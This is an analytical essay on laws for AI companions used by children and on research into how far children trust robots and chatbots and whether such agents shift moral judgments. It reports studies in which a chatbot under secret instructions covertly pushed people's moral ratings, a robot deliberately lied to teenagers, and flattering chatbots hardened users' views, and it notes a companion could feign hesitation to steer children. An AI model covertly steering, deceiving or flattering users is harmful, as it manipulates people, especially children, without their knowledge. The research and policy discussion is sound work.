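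Outside China, legislators have mostly avoided regulating the values that chatbots teach children, with good reason. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to self-harm, but citizens disagree about the ethics of eating meat, and a legislature that ruled on it would be taking a side.

Rules about design avoid this problem. Secret steering works best when a companion remembers the child, shows more warmth when the child agrees and discourages the child from talking to other people. A law can restrict all three without deciding whether vegetarians are right, and it would hinder a companion that promoted eating meat as much as one that promoted vegetarianism. The case for fixed rules on values is therefore strongest when the rules limit how a companion may influence a child but not which conclusions the companion may reach.

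### Age checks, privacy and evasion

Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, objects to age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and blanket bans. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying measures that failed for social media, and that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August 2026 could create a patchwork of rules that protects children poorly. The report instead proposes a "child flag" that parents could turn on when setting up a child's device. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content.

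California's age signal is similar to a voluntary flag, except that it is mandatory. A voluntary flag protects only children whose parents remember to set it, and those parents are also the most likely to use the other controls.

The privacy objection is stronger, because a company may have to scan adults' faces or identity documents to keep a nine-year-old away from some features. New York requires companies to delete this information immediately, with narrow exceptions, and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous. These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. A company in California can avoid checking ages by treating every user as a child, but its adult customers would then have to accept one-hour sessions and no memory.

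Children will try to get around the checks. A child who borrows a parent's phone sends an adult's age signal, and one who gave a false age when setting up a tablet may do the same. New York's law requires methods that "reasonably guard against circumvention" but sets no maximum failure rate. Most of the American checks start in 2027, so there are no figures yet on how many children get around them.

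Usage surveys show that existing age limits have not kept younger children out. The surveys don't measure evasion, since some of these children may have had a parent's help or used a product meant for their age. But they suggest that a minimum age in the terms of service achieves little.

The fact that some children lie about their age is a better argument for extending some protections to everyone than for giving up on protections, which it is sometimes used to justify. If a companion never pleads with any user to stay, a nine-year-old who lied about their age is protected too.

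### Free speech and lost benefits

The American laws could also fail in court. Xin points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to show as editorial judgment. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, may be a bigger problem for New York. California still let parents buy the games for their children, whereas New York gives parents no way to obtain a companion that offers opinions.

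New York could reply that a chatbot has no personal opinions, so the law only stops companies from deceiving children. That argument is strong for a companion that claims to love a child. It is weaker for opinions, because animals in children's books often have opinions and people don't consider that deceptive. The ban on opinions seems to me the part of the law most vulnerable to a legal challenge. If a court struck it down, the rest could survive, because the legislature made the provisions severable.

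Strict rules can also deprive children of useful products. A companion in New York couldn't ask a child how her exam went if she had told it earlier that she was dreading it. A shy child who likes practising conversation with a friendly character may lose that character. Companies may also exclude children rather than meet the rules for serving them. Under SB 1119, a company that excludes children has to check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids nearly all the other duties.

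Supporters of these laws can answer that no long-term study has shown that companions benefit children either, and that an AI tutor can teach fractions without claiming to have feelings. This is a fair argument for restricting simulated love and flattery, which few children need from a machine. But memory has obvious uses, so California's approach of keeping it off until a parent turns it on seems better than New York's near-ban.

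### Whether the companion may answer the nine-year-old

In China, the companion that tells a nine-year-old whether it is wrong to eat animals would need a guardian's consent to talk with the child at all, and it couldn't play an older brother. It could probably give either opinion about meat, but it couldn't give an opinion about Taiwan that contradicts the government's position. In the EU, the companion might break Article 5 of the AI Act if it steered the child for a year, for example into a diet that made her ill, but a single answer wouldn't come close.

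In California, the companion could still give its opinion after July 2027, but it shouldn't claim that thinking about pigs makes it sad or praise the child lavishly for refusing a sausage. By default, it wouldn't remember what the child said last week, so Nora's parents would have had to turn on her companion's memory before it could influence her from one week to the next.

From January, a companion in New York is not allowed to tell the child "I think it's wrong", even if the child begs for an opinion and the parents approve. It may explain why people disagree. It may also say "your parents believe it's wrong, and here is why", because that isn't its own opinion.

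But the companion might still be allowed to say "Eating animals is wrong", since that sentence doesn't present the view as a personal opinion. The attorney general could close this loophole, or a court might read the law more broadly. If neither happens, the law would discourage the more honest answer, in which the companion at least tells the child that this is one view among others. How much harm that would do depends on whether a nine-year-old hears any difference between the two sentences, and on how readily children believe a machine.

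## How far children trust conversational agents

Even preschoolers don't believe everything a machine tells them. In experiments, they tend to reject new words from a robot or voice assistant that has given familiar things the wrong names. But children can only catch a machine's mistakes on subjects they already know something about. A four-year-old can tell when a robot misnames a spoon, but a nine-year-old has no similar way to check what a companion says about whether eating animals is wrong.

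### How the experiments work

Selective trust is a child's tendency to accept information from some informants and not others. Psychologists usually measure it in two steps. First, an informant (a person, robot or voice assistant) names objects the child already knows, either correctly or with obvious errors, such as calling a ball a shoe. Then the same informant gives an unfamiliar object an invented name, such as "modi". The child can't know whether the name is right, so accepting it is a sign of trust in the informant.

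Some researchers give each child a single informant and record whether the child accepts new words from it. Others have two informants disagree and make the child choose. A forced choice shows only which informant the child prefers, because a child who picks the robot's word might also have believed the person if the robot hadn't been there.

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, had 120 Singaporean children aged three to five each watch a single informant, either a robot or an adult, name familiar objects accurately or inaccurately. At every age, children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult. The older children distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate adult about equally, but the younger ones trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate adult.

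Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, also found that children were more lenient towards people than machines. They randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of four, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human. The children trusted the accurate devices and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted the humans either way. Perhaps young children assume that an adult who calls a ball a shoe is joking, but don't expect a machine to joke.

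This is mildly reassuring for parents deciding whether to permit a talking toy, since a four-year-old may well stop trusting a toy that calls a cat a dog. But modern chatbots rarely make such obvious mistakes. A child will come to trust a companion that is right about a thousand ordinary facts, and may then believe its claims about things nobody can check. Neither experiment tested whether trust earned by naming objects carries over to moral opinions, so parents who permit a companion for its facts can't rule that out.

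The method could also help when an adult seeks a child's assent. The adult could ask the companion a question the child can answer better, such as how to play a game the family invented, and let the child catch the mistakes.

### When a machine competes with a person

Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, summarizes a study in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent human, while three-year-olds had no preference. Whether the robot looked like a person or a truck made no difference. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, found a similar pattern with informants who didn't speak. Three-year-olds noticed who was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while five-year-olds trusted the accurate informant.

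Children may trust a robot more than a human when both are reliable. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a human naming objects. The children preferred whichever had been accurate, but tended to favour the robot when both had been.

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested explanations instead of names, with 310 American children aged four to six. Each child first said whether they knew most about Alexa, Siri or Google Home. The researchers then asked whether the child would put a science question, such as how fish breathe underwater, to that voice assistant or to a person. Next, the child heard an explanation from each and said which they liked. One explanation was informative (fish take in water through their gills). The other was circular (little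 more than that fish breathe underwater and don't live on land).

In the first experiment, where the person was "a child like you", the children preferred to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations, whether or not they were circular. In the second experiment, the person was a teacher, and the children still preferred the assistant.

Haber and colleagues' second experiment only partly supports their suggestion that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations. Over the five questions, children were more likely to side with the assistant when it gave the informative explanations. When the teacher gave them instead, the children were evenly split over who was better at answering science questions. The children did notice quality, but they were already inclined to favor the assistant.

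It is unclear why many children trusted the assistant before it had explained anything. They never heard it speak, because an experimenter read both explanations aloud over a video call. They saw a photograph of the device they knew best and a picture representing a teacher at their school. Their trust may therefore have reflected Alexa's reputation or simply its familiarity.

A child who accepts a circular explanation of how fish breathe may also accept a circular explanation of why an AI companion is safe. This is a good reason to have a person, rather than the companion, explain the product when seeking the child's assent. Parents may also overestimate how easily a teacher or another adult can correct what the companion says.

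### Why the studies disagree

Age explains some of the differences, but trust doesn't simply rise or fall as children grow up. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, describe earlier research in which four- and five-year-olds preferred to learn facts from people rather than voice assistants, the opposite of what Haber and colleagues found. Haber and colleagues cite a study in which seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely than younger children to take factual questions to an assistant, but in their own second experiment, six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did.

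In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, 168 children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with a human or robot partner that was right at first and then began making mistakes. The older children trusted their partner less than either the younger children or a separate group of adults did, and its mistakes made them even more sceptical. Older children may be more discriminating, asking machines more factual questions but forgiving fewer errors. That would fit most of these results, though none of the studies set out to test it.

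Findings also depend on whether children are asked which source they would use or which they trust. Goldstein and colleagues interviewed 123 fourth- and fifth-graders about how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", an invented word. In 74% of their answers, the children chose "platforms", the researchers' term for sources such as Google and books, over people. But they rated people as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning from them more. Children may use a machine because it is convenient, so surveys of how many use chatbots don't reliably show how many trust them.

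Some researchers show children videos or pictures of a robot, and others let children interact with one in person. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, had preschool and school-age children play with a person or a humanoid robot in the same room, and studied how trust was won, lost and restored. They found no substantial difference between the two partners. The children who watched Stower and colleagues' videos tended to favour the robot, perhaps because a robot on a screen is a novelty that never has to respond to them. The tasks also differed, so live contact may not explain the difference in results.

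Researchers scripted the errors in the naming experiments and made them blatant, but a chatbot built on a large language model generates its own speech and makes mistakes that sound sensible. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes earlier research in which children trusted ChatGPT's solution to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical, although the answer was wrong. It also reports that children are more likely to trust generative AI too much on unfamiliar subjects. Children are therefore probably worse at protecting themselves from a real chatbot's errors than the preschool experiments suggest.

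### Robots that seem to think or feel

Children also respond to what they believe is going on inside a machine. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed six- to nine-year-olds pictures of robots that differed only in their colour and in how they were described.

| Robot | What the researchers said it could do | How children rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Understand, remember, make choices and talk | The smartest, and the one they most wanted to learn from |
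| Feeling | Feel happy, sad or loving, and know what is nice and what is mean | The nicest |
| Bodily | Feel hunger, pain, tiredness and sickness | Less smart than the thinking robot and less nice than the feeling one |
| Control | None of these things | Lowest on every measure |

These ratings come from two studies with 191 children in all. In a third study, 96 children chose between robots. Half of them heard a thinking robot and a feeling robot give different names to an unfamiliar object. From about age seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name more often than chance.

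The other half heard that the robots had given different amounts of stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none, and chose which robot to copy. They had no preference between the thinking and feeling robots at any age. This choice is closer to a question of values, but the researchers never told the children how much each robot gave, so they couldn't tell which was more generous.

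A few sentences of description changed whose statements children accepted. A company that tells a child its companion "understands you" may therefore raise the child's trust before the first conversation. When a company asks for permission or assent, it should describe what the product does without suggesting that it has thoughts or feelings.

Many children will assume on their own that a device has an inner life. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, interviewed 127 children aged four to eleven about Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot. The children attributed some thoughts, feelings or moral standing to all three, though older children did so less. The researchers also asked whether Alexa, after saying something that made a person cry, could have chosen to do otherwise. Answers to such questions changed with age, as children came to understand differently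 what machines can do. A child who thinks the device chooses its own words will find it harder to grasp that a company decides how it answers, which a child needs to know before assenting.

Psychologists call this habit of attributing human characteristics to other things anthropomorphism. The review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* covers 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and finds four features of chatbots that encourage it. Three of these are a human-like persona, supportive companionship and a non-human character, such as a fantasy creature. The last suggests that coherent conversation can be enough to make children anthropomorphize a chatbot, even without a human appearance. This fits the finding that children trusted a truck-shaped robot as readily as a humanoid one.

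The fourth feature is help that adapts to the child, which is also what makes a good tutor. So even if an AI tutor only teaches fractions, a school can't assume that children will see it as a mere tool. The review also finds that children explain breakdowns in conversation in human terms. A child might decide, for example, that a chatbot is cross because it has stopped answering. The review sorts children's reactions into types, so it is a better guide to which reactions can occur than to how common they are.

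### Teenagers and large language models

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how a chatbot's style affects trust among 284 Americans aged eleven to fifteen. Each participant and one of their parents read two conversations, written with GPT-4.5, about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot said it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the other, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and described what many students go through. Both chatbots advised the student to talk to the group.

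| | Chatbot that said it cared | Chatbot that said it had no feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Young people's trust (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Young people's emotional closeness (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Young people who preferred it | 67% | 14% |
| Parents who preferred it | 53% | 29% |

The rest liked both equally, and the percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. Style had a much bigger effect on closeness than on trust. The difference in trust was small, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among the results that held up in further checks. They measured trust with a single item, "I can trust", which doesn't specify what the chatbot is trusted to do. The participants also read someone else's conversation, and talking with a companion for months could have a stronger or weaker effect.

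Young people who preferred the caring chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. The study can't show whether the preference or these problems came first. But it suggests that the children most eager to agree to a warm companion may be the most likely to rely on it too much, so their eagerness isn't reassuring.

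Parental permission may not correct for this, since more than half of the parents also preferred the caring chatbot. (The paper doesn't make clear whether they were choosing for themselves or for their child.) This supports fixed rules like New York's, which would probably prohibit much of what the caring chatbot said.

Teenagers don't always want warmth from a chatbot. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), most of the Chinese middle-school students had fairly high trust in AI, but mainly as a tool for learning. Many avoided emotional subjects. Some found chatbots too compliant, and one said that "conflict is a crucial part of emotional experience". Their parents and teachers encouraged them to use AI for schoolwork but said almost nothing about using it for feelings or relationships. Much of the contrast with the young Americans may arise because these students were describing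 their own habits, while the Americans were reacting to a sample conversation.

Trusting a machine as a teacher is risky because students may believe it when it says something false. In *Deception detection in educational AI*, Salem and Sumi (2024) had a robot head give ten short talks, eight of them deceptive, to 22 Japanese students aged fourteen and fifteen. In one deceptive talk, the robot said that Suriname, a tropical country, is known for its cold weather and that people there eat penguins for dinner. Most of the students thought the robot was telling the truth, and all of them were surprised when the researchers revealed the deception. Students were more likely to believe the robot completely when it had a human face than when it had an anime face.

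The experiment was small, and no human teacher gave the same talks for comparison, so we can't rule out that the students believed whatever they heard in school. Still, it is striking that preschoolers reject new words from a robot that misnames familiar objects, while these fourteen-year-olds believed a robot's claim about penguins in Suriname. The teenagers surely reason better, but few of them knew anything about Suriname.

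The students and the school agreed to the experiment, but Salem and Sumi did not ask the parents. They considered the experiment safe, and according to a university checklist, it didn't need ethical approval. The students knew that taking part was voluntary, but judging by their surprise, they didn't know that the robot would lie, so they could hardly have agreed to that.

### Facts, health and moral questions

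Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi review earlier experiments and find that children's trust in technology depends on the subject. Children tend to prefer advice from technology about plain facts, history, machines and some areas of science, but not about personal, emotional or moral questions, or about biology or psychology. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Epistemic Trust of 3- to 6-Year-Olds in Digital Voice Assistants*, found that even preschoolers were more inclined to ask a voice assistant about nature than about social matters. Younger children make less of a distinction between subjects. Flanagan and colleagues cite research in which they were more willing than older children to trust an assistant with personal information as well as facts.

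Health is hard to classify because it is partly biological and partly personal. If children treat it like biology, they may be warier of a chatbot's health advice than of its answers about geography, but none of these experiments tested that directly. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi list health among the subjects for future work. The closest evidence comes from two of Salem and Sumi's deceptive talks, in which the robot tried to sell students a supposedly healthy sugarcane juice and a trip to a museum. When the robot had a human face, students said yes to 59% of these offers. That is a high rate for a robot's sales pitch, but the researchers didn't compare it with the same pitch from a person.

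A parent who permits an AI tutor because the child trusts it on science therefore can't assume that the child trusts it equally on everything else. The pattern is also somewhat reassuring about values, because children seem to have some sense that they shouldn't take moral questions to a machine. But a companion may offer moral views without being asked, and it may not seem like a machine. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite research in which children preferred a moral adviser who was good with emotions to one who was intelligent, and they suggest that robots with emotions might influence children's moral development. If so, a companion that claims to feel sad for the pigs might gain a moral authority that a search engine lacks.

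On disputed moral questions, a companion also can't make an error as clear as calling a ball a shoe. A child can notice if a companion approves of hitting a classmate. But a companion that is right about hitting and lying has shown only that it gets the easy questions right, just like a robot that knows the word "ball".

### Sounding sure about right and wrong

Chatbots usually sound sure of themselves, and young children find that persuasive. In *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust*, Shimek describes research published in 2026 by psychologists in Montana and British Columbia. Younger children tend to prefer learning facts from a confident person, even one who lacks knowledge or has been wrong before. By about eight, they start to consider what the person is confident about.

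Children can also learn whether a particular speaker's confidence is a reliable sign of knowledge. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) reports three experiments with 662 children aged three to twelve. The children used how well a speaker's confidence had matched the speaker's knowledge to decide whom to learn from, and their understanding improved with age. The children who built chatbots with Ozturk and colleagues also trusted a chatbot more when its confidence matched its accuracy. But a chatbot can sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right, and then its confidence gives a child little help in judging its answers.

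Moral questions seem to reverse the effect. In *Sometimes Hesitancy is Key*, an early experiment by the same research group (Severson, Birch and colleagues, 2017), 44 children aged six to eight listened to a woman answer questions either confidently or hesitantly. Some children heard factual questions, such as which animal has no blubber, and others heard moral ones, such as whether a hungry seal, sea otter or sea lion should get the last piece of shrimp. The confident woman said it was "definitely the otter", while the hesitant one went through all three animals before guessing the otter.

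When the questions were factual, children thought the confident woman was smarter and agreed with her more, but they favoured the hesitant woman on moral questions. This was weak evidence because each group had only about eleven children. The 2026 research supports the moral finding, however, as it found that older children take hesitation over a moral dilemma as a sign of careful thought. Li and Kushnir (2025), in *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White*, similarly found that children appreciate people who approach moral dilemmas with humility.

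The advice that AI companions should hedge may suit factual questions better than moral ones. A chatbot that admits doubt about a fact gives a child fair warning, but expressing doubt about a moral question could make its opinion more convincing. A companion that says "Hmm, that's a hard one. I suppose it's wrong to eat animals" may impress a nine-year-old more than one that flatly says it is wrong. A company that wanted to steer children could train its companion to hesitate in this way. It would be safer for the companion to give a real reason for the opposing view, which the child can use, than to merely sound hesitant.

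New York's law may push companies in the other direction, from "I think it's wrong" to "Eating animals is wrong". A five-year-old may well find the second sentence more believable, because young children trust confident speakers. A nine-year-old might be more suspicious of it. These studies didn't compare the two sentences, and their hesitant speakers were people, so it isn't known whether children also mistake a machine's hesitation for thought. An adult seeking a child's assent could find out by asking, "When it says 'hmm', what do you think it's doing?"

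## Do conversational agents change children's moral judgments?

A child may trust a companion on facts but still ignore what it says about right and wrong. Researchers have rarely tested this directly by asking children a moral question, having a machine give its opinion, and asking them again. The closest experiment, from 2018, took place before children could talk with chatbots built on large language models and used a doll whose speech a researcher controlled.

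### A doll that said hitting was OK

In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), Williams, Breazeal and colleagues showed five short videos to 40 children aged four to ten and asked whether the action each described was "OK or not OK". Two videos were about moral wrongs (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about social conventions (taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare).

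Twelve of the children then played tic-tac-toe with My Friend Cayla, a doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. Another 14 played with an adult, and 14 had no partner. When the children answered the questions again, the doll or the adult answered first and always said "OK", but didn't argue if the child disagreed. The researchers counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK".

| Questions | Doll compared with no partner | Adult compared with no partner |
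|---|---|---|
| Moral | p = 0.033 | p = 0.208 |
| Conventions | p = 0.142 | p = 0.012 |
| All five | p = 0.048 | p = 0.004 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the partner had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. By that standard, the doll changed children's answers only about hitting and teasing, and the adult changed them only about costumes.

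This evidence is much weaker than it looks. With six comparisons, a p-value below 0.05 can easily occur by chance. A simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by six, to about 0.008, and only the adult's overall effect passes. Williams and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. The contrast between morals and conventions is weaker still, because the median child with the doll changed no moral answers but a third of the answers about conventions. The effect on conventions was not significant, probably because children without a partner also changed some of those answers.

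The groups were also small, with 12 children in one and 14 in the other. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects larger than about one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a few words from a doll.

Even the children who switched may not have changed their minds. Williams and colleagues suggest that some were just testing Cayla. One child stared at the doll when it first said "I think it's OK" and chose "not OK", then looked at it again on the next question and went along with it from then on. Others treated the doll as a younger child who needed correcting. One boy told it, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty," when it suggested opening a box that a researcher had told him to leave alone.

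The researcher used that box in a second test with 31 of the children, leaving each child with it for up to five minutes, either alone or with their partner. The partner, either the doll or the adult, urged the child once a minute to look inside. Eight children opened it early, six of whom were with the adult. The eight children who had the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than the children who had no partner. The doll may have got some children to say that a wrong was OK, but it almost completely failed to get them to do something they had been asked not to do.

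### Three robots and the length of a line

The other well-known experiment from that period tested conformity in visual judgments, not moral ones. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. Everyone else in a group gives the same wrong answer about which of three lines is as long as a fourth, and then the participant answers aloud. The right answer is obvious, so a participant who repeats the wrong one is probably giving in to the group.

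In this version the rest of the group was three humanoid robots, 58 centimetres tall, called Snap, Crackle and Pop. They gave wrong answers in 12 of 18 rounds. Of the 43 children, aged seven to nine, 22 did the test with the robots and 21 did it alone. The children with the robots made more mistakes than the others in those 12 rounds but not in the other six, and 74% of their mistakes (not of all their answers) matched the robots' answer. Two of the three lines were wrong in every round, so random mistakes would have matched the robots' answer about half the time.

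Adults took the same test and conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. That resistance may depend on the setting, since *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes another experiment in which adults did conform to robots. But *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026) describes a similar age difference in the wider research, where children under ten tend to conform and adults resist in many studies. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human peers, because it is hard to train children to give wrong answers convincingly, so we can't tell from their study whether three robots are more persuasive than three classmates.

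Conforming to a group's answer about a line is very different from changing a value. A child may see that the answer is A and still say "B" to avoid being the odd one out. Asch's participants tended to resist the group when they could write their answers privately. If a child's values had changed, the change would show in the child's judgments after the robots had left, in cases the robots had never mentioned, and in the child's behavior. Neither 2018 study looked for any of these signs.

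People can also change children's stated moral judgments. Lee and Song (2024), in *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, showed 30 three-year-olds pictures of kind acts and then had informants give odd opinions about the acts. The children were more likely to go along with the group when somebody was watching, which suggests that they changed their answers partly because they were being observed. Cayla was in the room when the children in the Cayla study gave their second answers, so its presence may have affected those answers too.

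### A chatbot that pushed adults both ways

Studies with adults have tested modern chatbots more directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and analysed the answers of 53, whose average age was 23. Each participant rated how immoral eight scenarios were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a father requires his son to become a pilot like him.

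After rating a scenario, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, they discussed the scenario, and the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses, such as the pressure the person in the scenario was under. If the rating was below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm and neglected duties. It mostly asked polite questions and never revealed which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about topics such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

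| Scenarios | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Not discussed (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot seems to have moved people towards both strictness and leniency, but more towards strictness. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

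They also conclude that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a participant could notice the influence and still like the chatbot, and the study doesn't report asking participants whether they noticed it.

### Would the ratings have drifted anyway?

The chatbot pushed every high rating down and every low rating up, but repeated ratings tend to move in those directions even without a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 today may be in a stern mood, and will probably give a rating closer to their usual one next time.

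The scenarios that nobody discussed don't solve the problem in the table, because they mix high and low ratings, whose drifts cancel out. The paper's main measure, a "persuasion index", has the same flaw. Suppose that, without any persuasion, one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4. In the persuaded condition, both changes count as successes for the chatbot, and the index averages 0.23. In the control condition, one counts as a fall and the other as a rise, and the index averages 0.10, so the chatbot would appear to have worked even if it had no effect.

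Teng and colleagues ran a further check for this problem. They split the undiscussed scenarios into those with starting ratings above 5 and those with starting ratings below 5, and compared each set with the scenarios the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. Over the first few minutes, ratings changed for the discussed scenarios but not for the undiscussed ones (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness), so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect.

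The check gives much weaker support to the claim that the effect lasted two weeks. By then the high ratings of undiscussed scenarios had also fallen (p = 0.005), in the same direction the chatbot had been pushing the others. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that persuasion lasted while the control ratings only drifted. But they don't report the more useful comparison, which is how far ratings changed from first to last for discussed and undiscussed scenarios that started equally high. If both had fallen to the same level, the chatbot would have made no lasting difference.

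By a rough calculation, drift alone could account for around three-quarters of the fall in the high ratings and two-thirds of the rise in the low ones in the Hong Kong study. *Moral conformity in a digital world* cites research in which people's moral judgments correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 when repeated six to eight days later. With a correlation of 0.65, a rating should keep about 65% of its distance from the average, which was about 6.1 at the start of the study. Drift would then take the high ratings from 7.48 to about 7.0 and the low ones from 3.19 to about 4.2. The correlation comes from other tests and a shorter interval, so these figures are only illustrative, but they are large enough to leave the lasting effect unproven.

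The evidence for the immediate effect has a different weakness. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the scenario in one condition and about cats or dogs in the other, and careful thought alone might soften an extreme rating, whichever way the chatbot was pushing. A chatbot that discussed the same scenario without taking a side would have been a better control. Better still, the researchers could have randomized the direction of the push for every scenario, not only for those rated exactly 5.

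### Advice without reasons

Moral advice may sway people even without much of an argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 American adults a dilemma in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor".

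| Source of the advice | Said pushing was right after advice in favour | Said pushing was right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

Drift can't explain these large differences, because the researchers assigned the advice at random and asked for only one judgment. Participants found the advice more plausible when it included an argument, but they were not detectably more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any way out of a painful choice and justify it afterwards.

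The experiment had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how far each kind of advice moved people from the judgments they would have made on their own. It took place in May 2023, using answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, and Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT no longer takes a side on this dilemma. Most people have no settled view about pushing a stranger off a bridge, and they might be harder to sway on a more familiar question.

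It is still worthwhile for a companion to give children honest reasons with its opinions, as has been proposed, because a child can check those reasons, now or as an adult. But if children are like these adults, an opinion will be just as influential with a reason as without one.

Much larger experiments on politics confirm that short conversations can change adults' attitudes, though usually by less. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a trial with more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters who spent about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

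A chatbot can also affect moral judgment without taking a position. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) describes a study in which flattering chatbots left people more convinced that they were right in a disagreement and less willing to repair the relationship. Such a chatbot might comfort a nine-year-old who has fallen out with a friend, but also make the child less willing to make up.

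### What recent studies of children have measured

Most recent research on children and language models addresses other questions. In *Empathy or Utility*, Oh, Zhang and Xu used a good design, randomly assigning 80 children aged four to eight to make up stories with a person or an AI. But they asked how the children thought people should treat that partner, not about the children's other moral judgments. The children believed that both the person and the AI deserved moral treatment, though for different reasons.

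*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* found that in 12 of the studies it reviewed, children thanked chatbots and showed them empathy, but also manipulated and verbally abused them without remorse. The review doesn't settle whether this behavior carries over to how children treat each other.

*Unpacking student engagement with everyday ethics in GenAI mediated dialogue* (Lakshmi, Thakare and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a classroom trial. It studied 23 pupils in Mumbai, aged ten and eleven, during a 20-hour ethics course. Each pupil chose a value, such as honesty or generosity, worked out what it meant to them, and built a "digital twin" chatbot that answered dilemmas using only that value. In one dilemma, parents ask a child to look after a younger sibling for an hour, but friends have just invited the child to play outside.

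The researchers sorted the pupils' 431 messages by the kind of moral thinking in them. The pupils applied a value to a situation or took a personal stand more often than they defined the value, and 40% of the messages were greetings, small talk or gibberish. The study shows that ten-year-olds can discuss ethics with a chatbot, but not that the chatbot improved their thinking, because it had no comparison group and didn't test the pupils before and after. The design is still attractive because the values come from the child, but a chatbot limited to those values can't easily challenge them.

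There are some hints of benefits among older students. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 university students discuss a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three, some with an AI teammate. The AI teammates strengthened or broadened the groups' moral reasoning. The World Economic Forum's *Our children risk learning to be human from a machine* (2026) reports that some teenagers use companions to rehearse difficult conversations or practise resolving conflicts. This could help them treat people better, but the Forum's account does not measure the results.

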